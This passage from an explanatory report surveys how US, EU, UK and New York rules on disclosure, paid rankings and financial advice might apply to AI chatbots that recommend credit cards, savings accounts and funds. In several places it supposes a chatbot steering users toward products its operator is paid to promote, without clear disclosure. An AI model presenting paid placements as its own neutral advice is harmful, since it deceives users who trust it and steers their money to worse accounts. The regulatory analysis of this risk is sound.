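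Unlike the claims against LendEDU, this argument doesn't require a false statement. Even if an operator never promised that its chatbot was unbiased, it could be abusive to take money for sending people to a worse account when they reasonably trusted the chatbot. The circular also covers indirect benefits, such as useful data, so favouring a bank that buys a lot of AI services from the operator might be a problem even if the bank pays no referral fee.

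The circular excluded advertising that is clearly separate from the recommendations. Relevant factors included visual separation and whether the tool presents paid content as its own recommendation. A labelled card below ChatGPT's answer fits that exception fairly well. Copilot's "ad voice", which explains why an ad suits the user, fits it less well.

It is uncertain whether the law covers a general chatbot. It applies to a company that offers a consumer financial product or service, or to an affiliate that helps such a company provide its products. The circular suggested that the law covers some comparison tools because they provide financial advisory services or act as loan brokers, but it didn't discuss chatbots that answer questions about credit cards as well as unrelated subjects such as recipes.

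The CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) calls the decision "not necessarily final", but says the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them. It also says the CFPB is cutting its enforcement to what the law requires, partly because its work overlaps with that of the FTC and state regulators.

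The withdrawal didn't make paid steering legal. The National Consumer Law Center, which helps lawyers who represent consumers, notes that the underlying laws are unchanged and that the CFPB didn't criticise the reasoning in any particular circular (NCLC (2025)). Courts can still find that reasoning persuasive, and a future director could easily restore the documents. But the CFPB, the federal agency that had described the problem most clearly, has said it won't prioritise acting on that description. A Senate resolution, S.J.Res. 168, would overturn the circular's withdrawal, according to ModernAction's *Online steering of financial products*.

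The FTC's rules on deceptive advertising still apply. Its policy since 2015 has been that an ad can be deceptive if people mistake it for independent content, even when all its claims about the product are true. An unlabelled paid recommendation in the chatbot's ordinary voice could easily be deceptive in this way, but the FTC would need the company's records to show that someone paid for it.

### Paid rankings in Europe

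EU law deals more directly with paid rankings. Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned companies from showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing ads or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. According to the amending directive, such a payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale. LendEDU's price per click would almost certainly have counted as such a payment.

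The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology the company uses, so a chatbot's list of three savings accounts could qualify. An answer may not always count as a "search result", particularly if the chatbot names a bank without running a search. The rule is also hard to apply when a bank pays a comparison site and the chatbot copies the site's list. The site must disclose the payment, but the chatbot company received nothing and may not know about it.

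A duty to disclose paid rankings doesn't by itself let anyone inspect the ranking system. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require the very large platforms and search engines it has designated to explain how their algorithms work and to provide data. These services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers studying certain risks to society can also request data. These powers apply to a chatbot only if the designation covers the service that produced the answer.

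Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, said in 2025 that it didn't plan to write special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty. The duty requires financial firms within the FCA's remit to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. The FCA's routine power to demand information mainly covers firms it has authorised, so it could ask a British bank about payments to a chatbot company much more easily than it could ask an unauthorised AI developer for its system prompts.

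### Why a chatbot usually isn't a financial adviser

Regulated financial advisers generally have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep records that a regulator can inspect. These rules would help investigators, but general chatbots often fall outside them, partly because of what users ask about.

The US Investment Advisers Act covers people in the business of giving advice about securities, such as shares and funds, for compensation. Ordinary savings accounts and credit cards aren't securities, so a chatbot could recommend them without becoming an investment adviser. In Britain, recommending an ordinary savings account isn't regulated investment advice either, but arranging loans or introducing people to lenders can require separate authorisation.

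Funds are a harder case. The US law exempts genuine publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave everyone the same advice. A chatbot that asks about someone's age, savings and plans before naming a fund looks much less like a newsletter. The company running it could argue that it sells a general-purpose tool and isn't in the business of investment advice. That argument is weaker if the company promotes the chatbot for personal finance and lets people link their accounts.

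Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Investment Advisers Act, to explain how it views investment advice given through AI agents. Their concerns include the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. A broker that puts a chatbot in its own app is still a regulated broker, so the uncertainty is mostly about companies such as OpenAI and Google.

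### New York asks about AI agents

The New York State Department of Financial Services regulates banks and insurers in the state. Its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said in June 2026 that the department was working out how its existing consumer protections should apply to AI agents that make purchases or arrange financing, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. Around the start of December, she issued a formal request for information.

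PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the regulators want to know who is paying when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) doesn't mention payment. It says the request covers four areas: uses, benefits and risks; data use and training; agents' actions and the controls on them; and cybersecurity. It also reports that the department has found consumers using agents to discover products and compare prices, the uses where a commission could matter most.

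The request invites financial companies, AI developers and other fintech businesses to describe their practices, but it doesn't order them to hand over contracts or system prompts. The department will use the answers to inform its future policy. If it later wants to check what companies say about payments, it could start with the banks and insurers it supervises, which would have their own copies of any deal.
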